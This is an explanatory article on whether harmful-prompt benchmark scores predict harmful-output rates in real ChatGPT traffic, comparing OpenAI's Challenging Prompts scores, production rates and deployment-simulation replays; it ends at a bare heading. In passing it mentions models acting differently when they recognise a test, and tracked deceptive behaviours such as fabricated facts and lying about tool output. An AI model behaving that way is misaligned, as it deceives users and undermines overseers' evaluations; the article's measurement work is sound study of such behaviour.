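# Whether benchmark safety scores predict harmful-output rates on real user traffic

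## What a benchmark score and a real-traffic rate each measure

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model for harmful output before releasing it. They usually use a harmful-prompt benchmark, a fixed set of requests written or chosen to elicit harmful output. The score is the share of responses that are unsafe or, inversely, the share that are refusals. Developers publish these scores in system cards, the documents that accompany a release, and researchers use them to compare models from different companies. Once released, a model answers whatever its users type, and most of that is harmless. Whether its benchmark score predicts the rate of harmful output among those users is an empirical question, and only a handful of studies have measured both the score and the rate.

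Nearly all published measurements of private chat traffic come from one company, OpenAI, which measured its own models with its own graders. A grader is a model or classifier that labels a response harmful or not under a written policy. Researchers outside the companies have to rely on smaller, public collections of chat logs.

### The two quantities

Naphade (2026), in *AIR-BENCH Live*, tested 14 models on 2,680 harmful prompts, with two for each of 335 kinds of risk in each of four languages. GPT-5.4-mini marked each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance, and a model's score is the mean. Each kind of risk counts equally, however often people make such requests. Most benchmarks use simpler marking. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely on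 the share of responses that pass or fail. They object to calling this share a probability of unsafe behaviour because it is a frequency on those particular prompts.

Unlike a benchmark score, a harmful-output rate is measured over all assistant turns (single replies by the model) in a body of traffic. It is the share of those turns that are harmful under a stated policy, usually given per 100,000 turns. When the traffic comes from a released model's real users, this is called the production rate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured it for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on conversations from two weeks of March 2026. Across eleven kinds of disallowed content, the rate ranged from 3.7 per 100,000 turns for unsafe help with self-harm to 110.2 for sexual content. The sample covers only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data,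 and it leaves out Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and all use of the model through other software.

A production rate breaks down into two factors for each kind of request:

production rate = sum over all kinds of request of (share of turns that are of this kind) × (share of those turns that the model answers harmfully)

A benchmark score has the same form, except that the first factor is the benchmark author's choice:

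benchmark failure rate = sum over all kinds of request of (share of test prompts of this kind) × (share of those prompts that the model answers harmfully)

Yu and colleagues apply the first formula to one category at a time. They multiply the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the category's prevalence among prompts that real users sent to a chatbot.

Authors choose the weights in very different ways. Some write prompts from a list of risks. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which its system cards also call Production Benchmarks, are real conversations that the company picked because earlier models had answered them badly. Representative prompts are conversations sampled uniformly from traffic, so their weights match those of the traffic. Deployment simulation uses them to forecast a production rate by replaying the opening of real past conversations through a new model and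 grading the next response. Most benchmarks give zero weight to requests that look innocent. Yet Williams and colleagues count replies that reinforce a user's delusions or encourage harmful dependence on the chatbot, and a user can receive either without asking for anything forbidden.

The second factor may also differ between the two formulas, because a model that recognizes it is being tested (evaluation awareness) may not treat a test prompt as it would treat a user's. The factor is also a probability, which testers often estimate from a single response. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its single most likely response. With 10,000 sampled responses per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful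 answer. Llama looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but less safe after about 1,000.

### Level, direction and order

People might use a benchmark score before a release to predict the level of harm (how many harmful outputs per 100,000 turns), the direction of change (whether the new version will produce more of them than the old one) or the order of models (which of several will do worst). Level is the hardest to get right. Williams and colleagues, who call accuracy in level "rate calibration", point out that a strongly calibrated score also gets direction right. But a score can rise and fall with the production rate and still be fifty times too high. Small changes are also hard to predict, because a forecast that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 cannot distinguish a 1.2-fold increase from a 1.2-fold decrease.

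Multiplicative error measures how far a forecast rate is from the actual rate. It is the larger of forecast/actual and actual/forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a behaviour whose real rate is 10 per 100,000. A forecast of 15 is wrong by 1.5×, and so is a forecast of 6.67. A ratio is useful because harms occur at very different rates, and an error of 5 per 100,000 is trivial when the actual rate is 110 per 100,000 but serious when it is 4. The ratio is undefined when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count and one turn to each sample. With this adjustment, zero events in 200,000 turns gives a rate of 0.25 per 100,000.

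The usual statistic for comparing order is rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures agree on the order of the same models. Spearman's version, written ρ, is calculated from the difference between each model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark ranks four models W, X, Y, Z from safest to least safe, and their production rates rank them W, Y, X, Z. The differences are 0, 1, 1 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × (4² − 1)) = 0.8. If the benchmark's only error had been to swap the safest and least safe models, ρ would be −0.8. Because ρ uses only ranks, it can equal 1 even when the benchmark gets every model's harmful-output rate wrong. A high ρ on few models is also weak evidence. Three models have only six possible orders, so a benchmark with no predictive value would get all three right one time in six.

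### How a benchmark can prefer the worse model

This example compares two hypothetical models on two kinds of harmful request. A blunt request contains words that make its purpose explicit, which researchers call triggering cues because they make refusal easy. An indirect request is for the same thing but does not state its purpose. The benchmark contains 90% blunt prompts and 10% indirect ones, while the harmful requests in real traffic are 10% blunt and 90% indirect.

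| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to blunt requests | 1% | 4% |
| Harmful answers to indirect requests | 20% | 8% |
| Benchmark failure rate | 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% | 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 8% = 4.4% |
| Failure rate on harmful requests in traffic | 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.1% | 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.6% |
| Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, if 0.1% of turns are harmful requests | 18.1 | 7.6 |

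This is a rank reversal, in which model A is safer than model B on one measure and less safe on another. Both measures are scored correctly, but model A is better at refusing the blunt requests that make up most of the benchmark and worse at refusing what users mostly send. The two models tie when blunt requests make up 80% of the mix, and A does better only when their share is higher.

A benchmark can also give the wrong direction of change. If A were the successor to B, its developer would report that the failure rate had fallen from 4.4% to 2.9%, even though harmful outputs in traffic had more than doubled. A reader who mistook A's 2.9% for a share of all turns would also expect 2,900 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, which is 160 times the actual number.

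This kind of reversal can happen only if each model does better than the other on some kind of request. If B did better on both blunt and indirect requests, no choice of weights could put A ahead. A crude test of a published ranking is therefore to check whether the leading model leads in every category or only in those with the most prompts. The test is crude because categories usually follow subject matter (weapons, fraud, self-harm), and the difference that matters may occur within every category, as the difference between blunt and indirect wording does here.

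### Rare harms need large samples

At 7.6 harmful outputs per 100,000 turns, an evaluator who reads 1,000 conversations will probably see none. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in *n* independent turns is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Seeing none in *n* turns therefore excludes, at 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 3/*n*. If a sample of 100,000 turns contains no harmful outputs, the true rate could still be 3 per 100,000. On a service that handles a billion turns a day, that would be 30,000 harmful outputs daily. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to state what its samples of 100,000 conversations can detect.

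Counts slightly above zero are hardly more informative than a count of zero. If the true rate is 3.7 per 100,000, the figure for self-harm in GPT-5.4, a sample of 100,000 turns contains about four events on average, but about 96% of such samples contain anywhere from one to eight. An apparent doubling from one version to the next could easily be noise. OpenAI gives one event in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its replay method can measure.

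Because its prompts are selected, a benchmark can include far more harmful requests than a sample of ordinary traffic of the same size. If 0.1% of turns are harmful requests, the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contain as many harmful requests as 520,000 turns of ordinary traffic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how strongly zero failures on 520 prompts favors half a given failure rate over the full rate. If the full rate is 1%, zero failures shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If it is 0.1%, the factor is only 1.3. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. However, the calculation applies only to the benchmark's own mix of prompts. Model A would pass nearly every prompt on a benchmark with no indirect requests, however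 large, even though it fails on 20% of indirect requests.

### Policy, grader and safety stack

Even if a benchmark's mix of prompts matched real traffic exactly, its harm rate could still differ from the production rate. Kaur stresses that a harm rate depends on the scoring rule and the sampling procedure as much as on the model.

Benchmarks and production measurements can use different policies on what counts as harmful. On *AIR-BENCH Live*, several models score 0.00, the worst possible mark, for "Advice in Heavily Regulated Industries", because the benchmark counts an answer there as a failure. None of the twenty categories that Williams and colleagues track in ChatGPT covers such advice, so the same reply could lower a model's benchmark score without changing its production rate. Companies' policies also differ from one another. Sheahan and Carroll dropped OpenAI's own categories when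 they compared models from several companies, because different labs draw the boundaries of permissible content differently.

Two graders can also apply the same policy differently. In a test for *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety evaluation, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 graded the same 190 responses under identical instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as compliance with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports a Fleiss' κ of 0.232 for a panel of seven safety graders, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Such disagreement can change which model appears safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) recounts a case with older models in which a rule-based grader found that one attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader put the rates at 64% and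 36%.

False alarms matter far more in traffic than on a benchmark because harmful outputs are much rarer in traffic. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses a grader that finds 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On 1,000 benchmark responses, of which 100 are harmful, it reports about 91, which is close to the true count. On 100,000 turns of traffic, of which 100 are harmful, it reports about 190, because it also flags about 100 of the 99,900 harmless turns. OpenAI's graders must wrongly flag a much smaller share of harmless turns, since a category measured at 3.7 per 100,000 cannot contain more than 3.7 false alarms per 100,000. This does not show how many of the 3.7 are genuine, and Williams and colleagues describe their measurement procedures as validated but possibly imperfect.

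Products surround a model with a safety stack, the filters and other safeguards that can block the model's output. Many of the filters are guard models, which are classifiers that label prompts or responses as harmful. Evaluators sometimes use guard models as graders too. A model-level rate counts the harmful outputs the model writes, while a system-level rate counts only those that get through the stack. Sheahan and Carroll used the full stack on both sides of their comparison, so their figures describe the deployed system "rather than the model in isolation".

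Benchmark scores do not always separate a model's own refusals from blocking by the provider's filters. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 have perfect scores of 1.00 on *AIR-BENCH Live*, which Naphade attributes entirely to moderation in the companies' APIs that blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The next-highest score, 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5, reflects the model's own answers. These scores therefore cannot be used to compare how often Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 themselves refuse, and the perfect scores carry over to real traffic only to the extent that the same filters also block the harmful requests users actually send.

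## OpenAI's hard-prompt scores against measured ChatGPT rates

OpenAI has published both benchmark scores and the rates of harmful output in ChatGPT for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The scores come from Challenging Prompts and appear in OpenAI's system cards. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, compared the two measures for nine kinds of disallowed content across three successive upgrades. The measures moved the same way in 16 of the 27 comparisons.

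### A test made from earlier failures

Until mid-2025, OpenAI's system cards reported scores on a "standard" set of requests for disallowed content, which its models had almost stopped failing. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), ChatGPT agent, a model that operates a web browser and a terminal for its user, has a perfect score of 1.000 in six of the set's eight categories and at least 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI described the set as saturated, meaning it no longer showed small improvements, and said it would soon stop publishing scores on it.

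OpenAI replaced the standard set with Challenging Prompts, a set of conversations that earlier models had handled badly. The conversations are in several languages, and most have many turns. Language models grade the replies, and the score is the share that do not break the relevant OpenAI policy. The new set separated models that the standard set could not. ChatGPT agent and its predecessor o3 had been level on the standard set, but on threatening harassment in the new set, the agent scored 0.803 and o3 scored 0.672.

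The ChatGPT agent card and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describe the conversations in the set as "representative of production data". OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them as "representative of challenging examples from production data" and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The later description is the accurate one, because how often a kind of conversation appears in the set depends on how badly older models handled it, and only loosely on how often users have it. A new model may also fail where older models did not, and a set made from the older models' failures will contain few prompts of that kind unless OpenAI adds them.

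### How OpenAI measured the production rates

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5 (August to November 2025), GPT-5.1 (November to December) and GPT-5.2 (December to January), and about 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All four models were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they reply. Graders built on GPT-5 Thinking read each conversation and labelled only its final assistant turn.

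The sample leaves out OpenAI's employees and its coding tool, Codex, along with the Temporary Chats, business accounts and other data mentioned above. Someone with a harmful purpose has an obvious reason to use Temporary Chat or withhold data from OpenAI, so the rates may understate deliberate misuse.

Production rates also drift while the model stays the same. In the median category, the rate varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI's changes to the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message, may explain some of this drift. A small difference between two models' production rates is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ, and Williams and colleagues give most weight to categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

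Benchmark scores do not directly measure the level of harm in traffic. GPT-5.4 failed 21.0% of the harassment prompts, while the graders found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 turns, a rate about 330 times lower. No single conversion factor works for every category, because the ratio for sexual content is about 60. Harassment was GPT-5.4's worst category on the benchmark, but its worst in traffic was sexual content, which it produced nearly twice as often as harassment.

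### Direction of change

The table gives the figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in that order. The last column is the rank correlation between the four benchmark figures and the four production figures. Williams and colleagues do not report this correlation, but it follows from their numbers.

| Category | Benchmark failures (%) | Harmful outputs per 100,000 turns | Directions right | ρ |
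|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4, 16.3, 7.7, 0.0 | 31.0, 23.6, 13.2, 11.4 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Self-harm | 5.1, 7.2, 4.7, 1.3 | 5.6, 5.5, 5.0, 3.7 | 2 of 3 | 0.8 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9, 8.7, 0.9, 3.4 | 2.4, 9.4, 7.2, 12.3 | 3 of 3 | 0.7 |
| Violence (graphic gore) | 9.1, 14.5, 9.1, 16.9 | 7.7, 11.3, 11.4, 13.7 | 2 of 3 | 0.6 |
| Harassment | 24.1, 29.4, 19.0, 21.0 | 32.0, 70.4, 56.0, 63.4 | 3 of 3 | 0.4 |
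| Sexual content | 5.4, 6.6, 3.9, 6.7 | 69.4, 53.0, 88.7, 110.2 | 1 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Hate | 11.7, 15.9, 2.1, 5.7 | 11.4, 38.0, 17.8, 39.0 | 3 of 3 | 0.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.8, 4.1, 2.1, 2.9 | 35.2, 19.7, 24.9, 15.9 | 0 of 3 | −0.8 |
| Extremism | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.1, 2.0, 0.8, 4.6 | 0 of 3 | none |

Random guessing would get the direction right for 16 or more of the 27 changes about 22% of the time. Some of the changes are too small to be worth predicting, such as the move in self-harm from 5.6 to 5.5, but the benchmark did no better on the larger ones. It got the direction right for 7 of the 13 changes in production rate of at least 1.5×. Three of the six misses were in extremism, two in violent wrongdoing and one in sexual content. OpenAI's replay of past conversations through the new model, covered in the next section, got 12 of the same 13 right.

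From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the benchmark failure rate rose in all eight categories that had any failures, and from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 it fell in all eight. Production rates rose in five of the nine categories and fell in four at the first upgrade, then fell in six and rose in three at the second. One explanation is that the benchmark scores mainly reflect how strict a model is overall. If so, they would give a developer some idea of whether a release is more permissive, but not much about which harm will become more common.

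For hate and harassment, the benchmark got the direction of change right at all three upgrades but wrong over the whole interval from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The hate failure rate halved, from 11.7% to 5.7%, while hateful output in ChatGPT more than tripled, from 11.4 to 39.0 per 100,000 turns. Harassment failures fell slightly while harassment in traffic doubled. The overall direction could be wrong because the sizes of the individual changes were wrong. At the GPT-5.2 upgrade, the hate score improved nearly eightfold but the production rate improved only about twofold, and later changes in the score did not make up the difference.

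### The violent-wrongdoing reversal

Violent wrongdoing covers compliance with requests about violent harm and related crimes. From safest to least safe, the four models rank GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1 on the benchmark and GPT-5.4, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5 by production rate. GPT-5 had the best score and the highest rate of harmful output. The rank differences are 3, 1, 2 and 2, and their squares sum to 18, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − (6 × 18)/(4 × 15) = −0.8.

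With only four models, this is weak evidence of a real inverse relationship. If the two rankings were unrelated, ρ would be −0.8 or lower one time in six, and this category has the worst correlation of the nine. The benchmark differences are also small, with the best and worst models 2.3 percentage points apart. Still, a developer who relied on the score would have expected more violent wrongdoing from GPT-5.1 than from GPT-5, but the rate fell by nearly half.

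Such a reversal could happen because the models differ in which requests they handle badly, as in the earlier example of blunt and indirect requests, or because users changed what they asked for between the two periods. For the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, OpenAI's replays favour a difference between the models. The replays use past conversations, so they do not depend on what users asked after the upgrade, and their rate still fell from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000. GPT-5.1 seems to have been safer than GPT-5 on ordinary conversations and less safe on the selected ones. For the step from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the cause is less clear, because the replay and the benchmark both pointed to a lower rate but the production rate rose.

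### When every model scores zero failures

None of the four models failed any extremism prompt, so their scores tied. Williams and colleagues count such a tie as a wrong prediction, which is a strict way to score the benchmark but reasonable for a developer who wants to know whether extremist output will rise. Without the ties, the benchmark's predictions were correct on 16 of 24 changes overall and 7 of the 10 larger ones.

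The set is probably too small to detect changes of this size. OpenAI does not state how many extremism prompts it contains. Later models scored 0.925, 0.962 and 0.981 on them, and the smallest set that can produce all three scores has 53 prompts, with four, two and one failures respectively. If the set has 53 prompts, a run with no failures rules out only failure rates above about 5.5%. If GPT-5 had failed 0.1% of such requests and GPT-5.4 had failed 4%, both would probably have scored 1.000 or close to it.

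The production counts are small too. In 200,000 conversations, a rate of 2.0 per 100,000 is about four extremist replies and 0.8 is one or two, so chance may explain the fall between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The rise to 4.6 for GPT-5.4 is less likely to be chance, since it represents around thirty replies in a larger sample. OpenAI introduced the harder set because the old one was saturated, but in this category the new one was already saturated for GPT-5.

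### Turning a score into a rate

A benchmark could be on the wrong scale and still be useful if there were a stable rule for converting its scores into production rates. Williams and colleagues tested this. For each category they fitted the equation

log(production rate) = α × log(benchmark failure rate) + β

to the figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's benchmark score and read off an estimate of its production rate. If α is 1, doubling the benchmark failure rate doubles the predicted production rate. If α is 0, the score carries no information. If α is negative, a worse score predicts less harm. The constant β absorbs the difference in scale. Their usual half-event adjustment avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

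Each line is fitted to only three points, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. The table compares each line's forecast with the measured rate. Its last column gives the error of a forecast that ignores the benchmark and assumes GPT-5.4 will have the same production rate as GPT-5.2.

| Category | Estimate from benchmark | Actual GPT-5.4 rate | Error | Error if GPT-5.2's rate is reused |
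|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence (graphic gore) | 12.1 | 13.7 | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| Self-harm | 4.5 | 3.7 | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Harassment | 47.6 | 63.4 | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 23.7 | 15.9 | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 6.6 | 12.3 | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Sexual content | 53.9 | 110.2 | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| Hate | 18.6 | 39.0 | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.7 | 11.4 | 16× | 1.2× |
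| Extremism | 0.1 | 4.6 | over 30× | 5× |

The benchmark estimates have a median error of about 1.9×, against 1.4× for reusing the old rate. The benchmark did better in some categories, but only by a small margin, and its two largest errors are far larger than any in the last column. For these nine categories, a developer who already knew GPT-5.2's production rates would have made better predictions by reusing them than by using the benchmark. Williams and colleagues corrected the benchmark estimates after seeing the outcomes, when they found an error in their original calculation. The correction improved the benchmark's results relative to their own method.

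Refitting the equation to the published, rounded figures shows where the bad estimates come from. For non-violent wrongdoing, α is about 0.8, a plausible slope. But GPT-5.2 failed 7.7% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 failed none, and the adjustment for zero counts turned that zero into a failure rate of roughly 0.16%. The line therefore predicted that harmful output would fall about twentyfold, while the measured rate in ChatGPT fell from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000. GPT-5.4 no longer failed on the conversations in the set, but it still failed almost as often as GPT-5.2 on others that users were having.

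For sexual content, the slope is about −1. Among the first three models, the one with the fewest benchmark failures had the highest production rate, and the one with the most had the lowest. GPT-5.4 had more failures than any of them, so the line gave it a low estimate, but its actual rate was the highest of the four. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative, at about −0.6. That estimate was only 1.5× too high. It was also in the right direction, because the negative slope meant that GPT-5.4's worse score lowered its predicted rate.

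### Scores that change when the test changes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows a different way a score can be misleading. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4, so its failure rate was more than double GPT-5.4's. OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate text that contained disallowed content. Its policies permit such translations, so the benchmark was counting acceptable answers as failures. A model could therefore score lower on this test just by becoming more willing to translate.

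OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published three months later, gives GPT-5.5 a hate score of 1.000. By then OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment tests. The three older models have the same hate scores as before the merger, although they had scored much lower on harassment (0.706 for GPT-5.1, for example). OpenAI probably did not retest them, in which case the row compares scores from two different tests. On violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.5 went from the best score of four models in April (0.979) to the worst in July (0.940), while the other three scores stayed the same. According to the card, scores for older models come from recent versions of them, and OpenAI's policies, graders and datasets change over time.

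These revisions also affect the comparison with production rates. Williams and colleagues took their benchmark figures from the GPT-5.4 card of March 2026. The GPT-5.5 card, published seven weeks later, has the same scores for GPT-5.4 but different ones for its predecessors. GPT-5.2's failure rate rises from 2.1% to 7.3% on hate and from 0.9% to 5.2% on sexual content involving minors. GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing falls from 16.3% to 1.0%. These changes are larger than OpenAI's caution that values "may vary slightly" would suggest.

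The April scores for hate and sexual content involving minors both improve between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in ChatGPT both categories got worse. The production rate changed by 1.5× or more in four categories at that upgrade. The March scores had the direction right in two of them, and the April scores in none. Two of the benchmark's seven correct directions on large changes therefore depend on which edition of the scores one uses.

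There is no comparable check for GPT-5.5. Its extremism score was 0.925, down from GPT-5.4's 1.000, and no earlier model in the series had any failures in that category. It would be useful to know whether extremist output in ChatGPT also rose, but OpenAI has since changed its measurement pipeline so much that it considers GPT-5.5's production rates impossible to compare fairly with its pre-release forecasts.

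### What hard prompts are for

Hard prompt sets are useful mainly for testing rare harms that a sample of ordinary traffic is likely to miss, and OpenAI does not present Challenging Prompts as a forecast of ChatGPT's harm rates. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million has less than a 10% chance of containing it, but an evaluator can write or select the dangerous request and test it as many times as needed. Evaluators can also test for harms that depend on a new capability, which old conversations can't reveal because they contain no requests that use it. OpenAI accordingly describes its replay method as a complement to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

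Sexual content involving minors comes closest to showing this advantage in the published data. GPT-5's production rate of 2.4 per 100,000 is about five replies in the sample of 200,000 conversations. At the next upgrade, the benchmark failure rate rose from 0.9% to 8.7%, a warning available without production data, and the production rate rose almost fourfold. However, the large change in GPT-5.2's score in this category between March and April weakens the example.

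A high failure rate can also be a reason to investigate. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, failed 29.2% of the gore prompts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.5, and two smaller models in the same family failed about 40%. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, does not mind gore that a user has asked for, but he sees the result as a sign that something else may be wrong with OpenAI's control of the model. For most of these categories, he cares more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts, and he welcomes OpenAI's growing use of real traffic.

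Hard-prompt sets are a better guide to severe harm when someone reads the failures, because the score gives a mild violation the same weight as a grave one. When GPT-5's faster version did significantly worse than GPT-4o on sexually exploitative content, OpenAI's researchers read the outputs and judged the violations to be of low severity.

In principle, a sample that deliberately over-represents dangerous conversations can also yield a production rate. Williams and colleagues suggest estimating rare harms this way in future, by oversampling conversations where failure is likely and then correcting for the skew. The correction requires knowing each conversation's chance of entering the sample. If one had a chance of 1 in 10 and another a chance of 1 in 10,000, a failure on the second must count a thousand times as much. OpenAI's cards don't give these probabilities for Challenging Prompts,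 and they can't be calculated from the only information provided, which is that earlier models handled the conversations badly.

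## Forecasting harm rates by replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation starts from conversations that OpenAI samples uniformly from ChatGPT traffic, so the share of harmful replies in a replay directly forecasts the production rate. Williams and colleagues tested it on the same upgrades as the benchmark, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories: the nine kinds of disallowed content in the benchmark comparison, two on users' mental health and dependence on the chatbot, and nine kinds of misaligned behaviour, most of them deceptive, such as inventing a tool's output. The replays predicted the direction of large changes better than the benchmark did, but their forecasts of the rates were only about as accurate as assuming that no rate would change.

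### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has six steps.

1. OpenAI picks user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the model in service. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and discards everything after it, including the old model's reply.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI does not yet track.
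4. The researchers add any new kind to their list and then freeze the graders, which means fixing the written instructions for every category.
5. The graders label the replies. If they find 50 harassing replies in 200,000, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
6. After release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The replay measures how often the new model responds harmfully to the mix of requests in real traffic. The forecast will be inaccurate if users' requests change after the release, or if the model responds differently in the replay than in the live product.

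The same graders label the replayed responses and the real traffic, so their mistakes tend to affect the forecast and the measured rate alike. This makes the comparison fair, but the two rates can match even when both are wrong. The comparison tests whether a replay predicts what OpenAI's graders will find in traffic.

Each replay covers a single reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier assistant turns. Replays may therefore miss faults that develop over several turns as the new model and a user respond to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns.

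### How close the forecast rates were

Williams and colleagues compared 60 pairs of forecast and actual rates (20 categories at each of three releases) and found a correlation of 0.91 between their logarithms. They used logarithms so that a doubling counts the same for a rare harm as for a common one. The median error was a factor of 1.5.

A correlation of 0.91 is easier to reach than it sounds because GPT-5.4's actual rates ranged from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000 turns, and misbehaviour that is common in one model is usually common in the next. Across the 20 categories published for GPT-5.4, its actual rates have a correlation of 0.88 with the replay forecasts and 0.87 with GPT-5.2's old rates. The high correlation mostly shows that replays can tell common failures from rare ones, which a developer can already do with production data.

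The table gives the GPT-5.4 results for disallowed content, with rates per 100,000 turns. The "no change" forecast uses GPT-5.2's production rate as the prediction for GPT-5.4.

| Category | Replay forecast | Actual rate | Replay error | Benchmark error | "No change" error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.5× | 1.6× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | 1.1× | 16× | 1.2× |
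| Violence (graphic gore) | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.2× | 1.1× | 1.2× |
| Sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 2.0× | 1.2× |
| Self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5× | 1.2× | 1.4× |
| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.1× | 2.2× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | 1.6× | 1.9× | 1.7× |
| Reinforcing delusions | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7× | none | 1.5× |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | none | 2.5× |
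| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5× | over 30× | 5× |

The replay was closer than the benchmark estimate in six of the nine categories where both exist. Most of its advantage came from non-violent wrongdoing, sexual content and extremism, where the benchmark estimates were worst. The benchmark was closer for harassment, self-harm and gore.

The replay forecast was too low in eight of the eleven categories, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates before a release. It underestimated harassment by a similar factor at all three upgrades (1.8× for GPT-5.1, 1.9× for GPT-5.2 and 1.7× for GPT-5.4). A steady bias like this is fairly easy to correct. The error on emotional reliance is more worrying, because the replay forecast a small fall from GPT-5.2's 12.6 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 32.1. Encouraging dependence may be a fault that builds up over several turns, though Williams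 and colleagues do not say what caused this error.

### Against a forecast of no change

Over all 20 categories, the replay was closer than the "no change" forecast in 11. For their formal test, Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. With a forecast rate *p* and *K* harmful replies in *N* turns, the score is

−[*K* × log(*p*) + (*N* − *K*) × log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

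and a lower score is better. On average, the replay's score was slightly worse than that of the "no change" forecast. The p-value was 0.66, so the test gave no support to the hypothesis that replays forecast more accurately.

This score gives common behaviours far more weight than rare ones, because it penalises misses more when *K* is large. Replay did badly on "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates that it is false. The replay forecast was 127.2 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 322.3 and GPT-5.2's rate had been 267.7. Replay lost about 70 times as much on that category as it gained by being closer on extremism. Its largest gain came from "lying about tools", where it forecast 198.2 against an actual 206.8 and an old rate of 65.0. On the eleven categories of disallowed content alone, the two forecasts have almost the same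 total score.

The replay was more accurate than the "no change" forecast in eight of the eleven categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5×, but in only three of the other nine. OpenAI emphasises the first figure in its summary of the research, arguing that large changes matter most for a release decision. However, a developer learns which categories changed a lot only after the release, and in those categories the "no change" forecast is by definition wrong by at least 1.5×. The Decoder's article *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the replay outperformed standard tests but omits the comparison with "no change".

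There is still good reason to prefer the replay, because a forecast of no change can never warn a developer that a new model is worse, however accurate it is on average. Pre-release tests are meant to give that warning, so for a release decision it is more useful to compare how well each method predicts whether the harm rate will rise or fall.

### Direction of change

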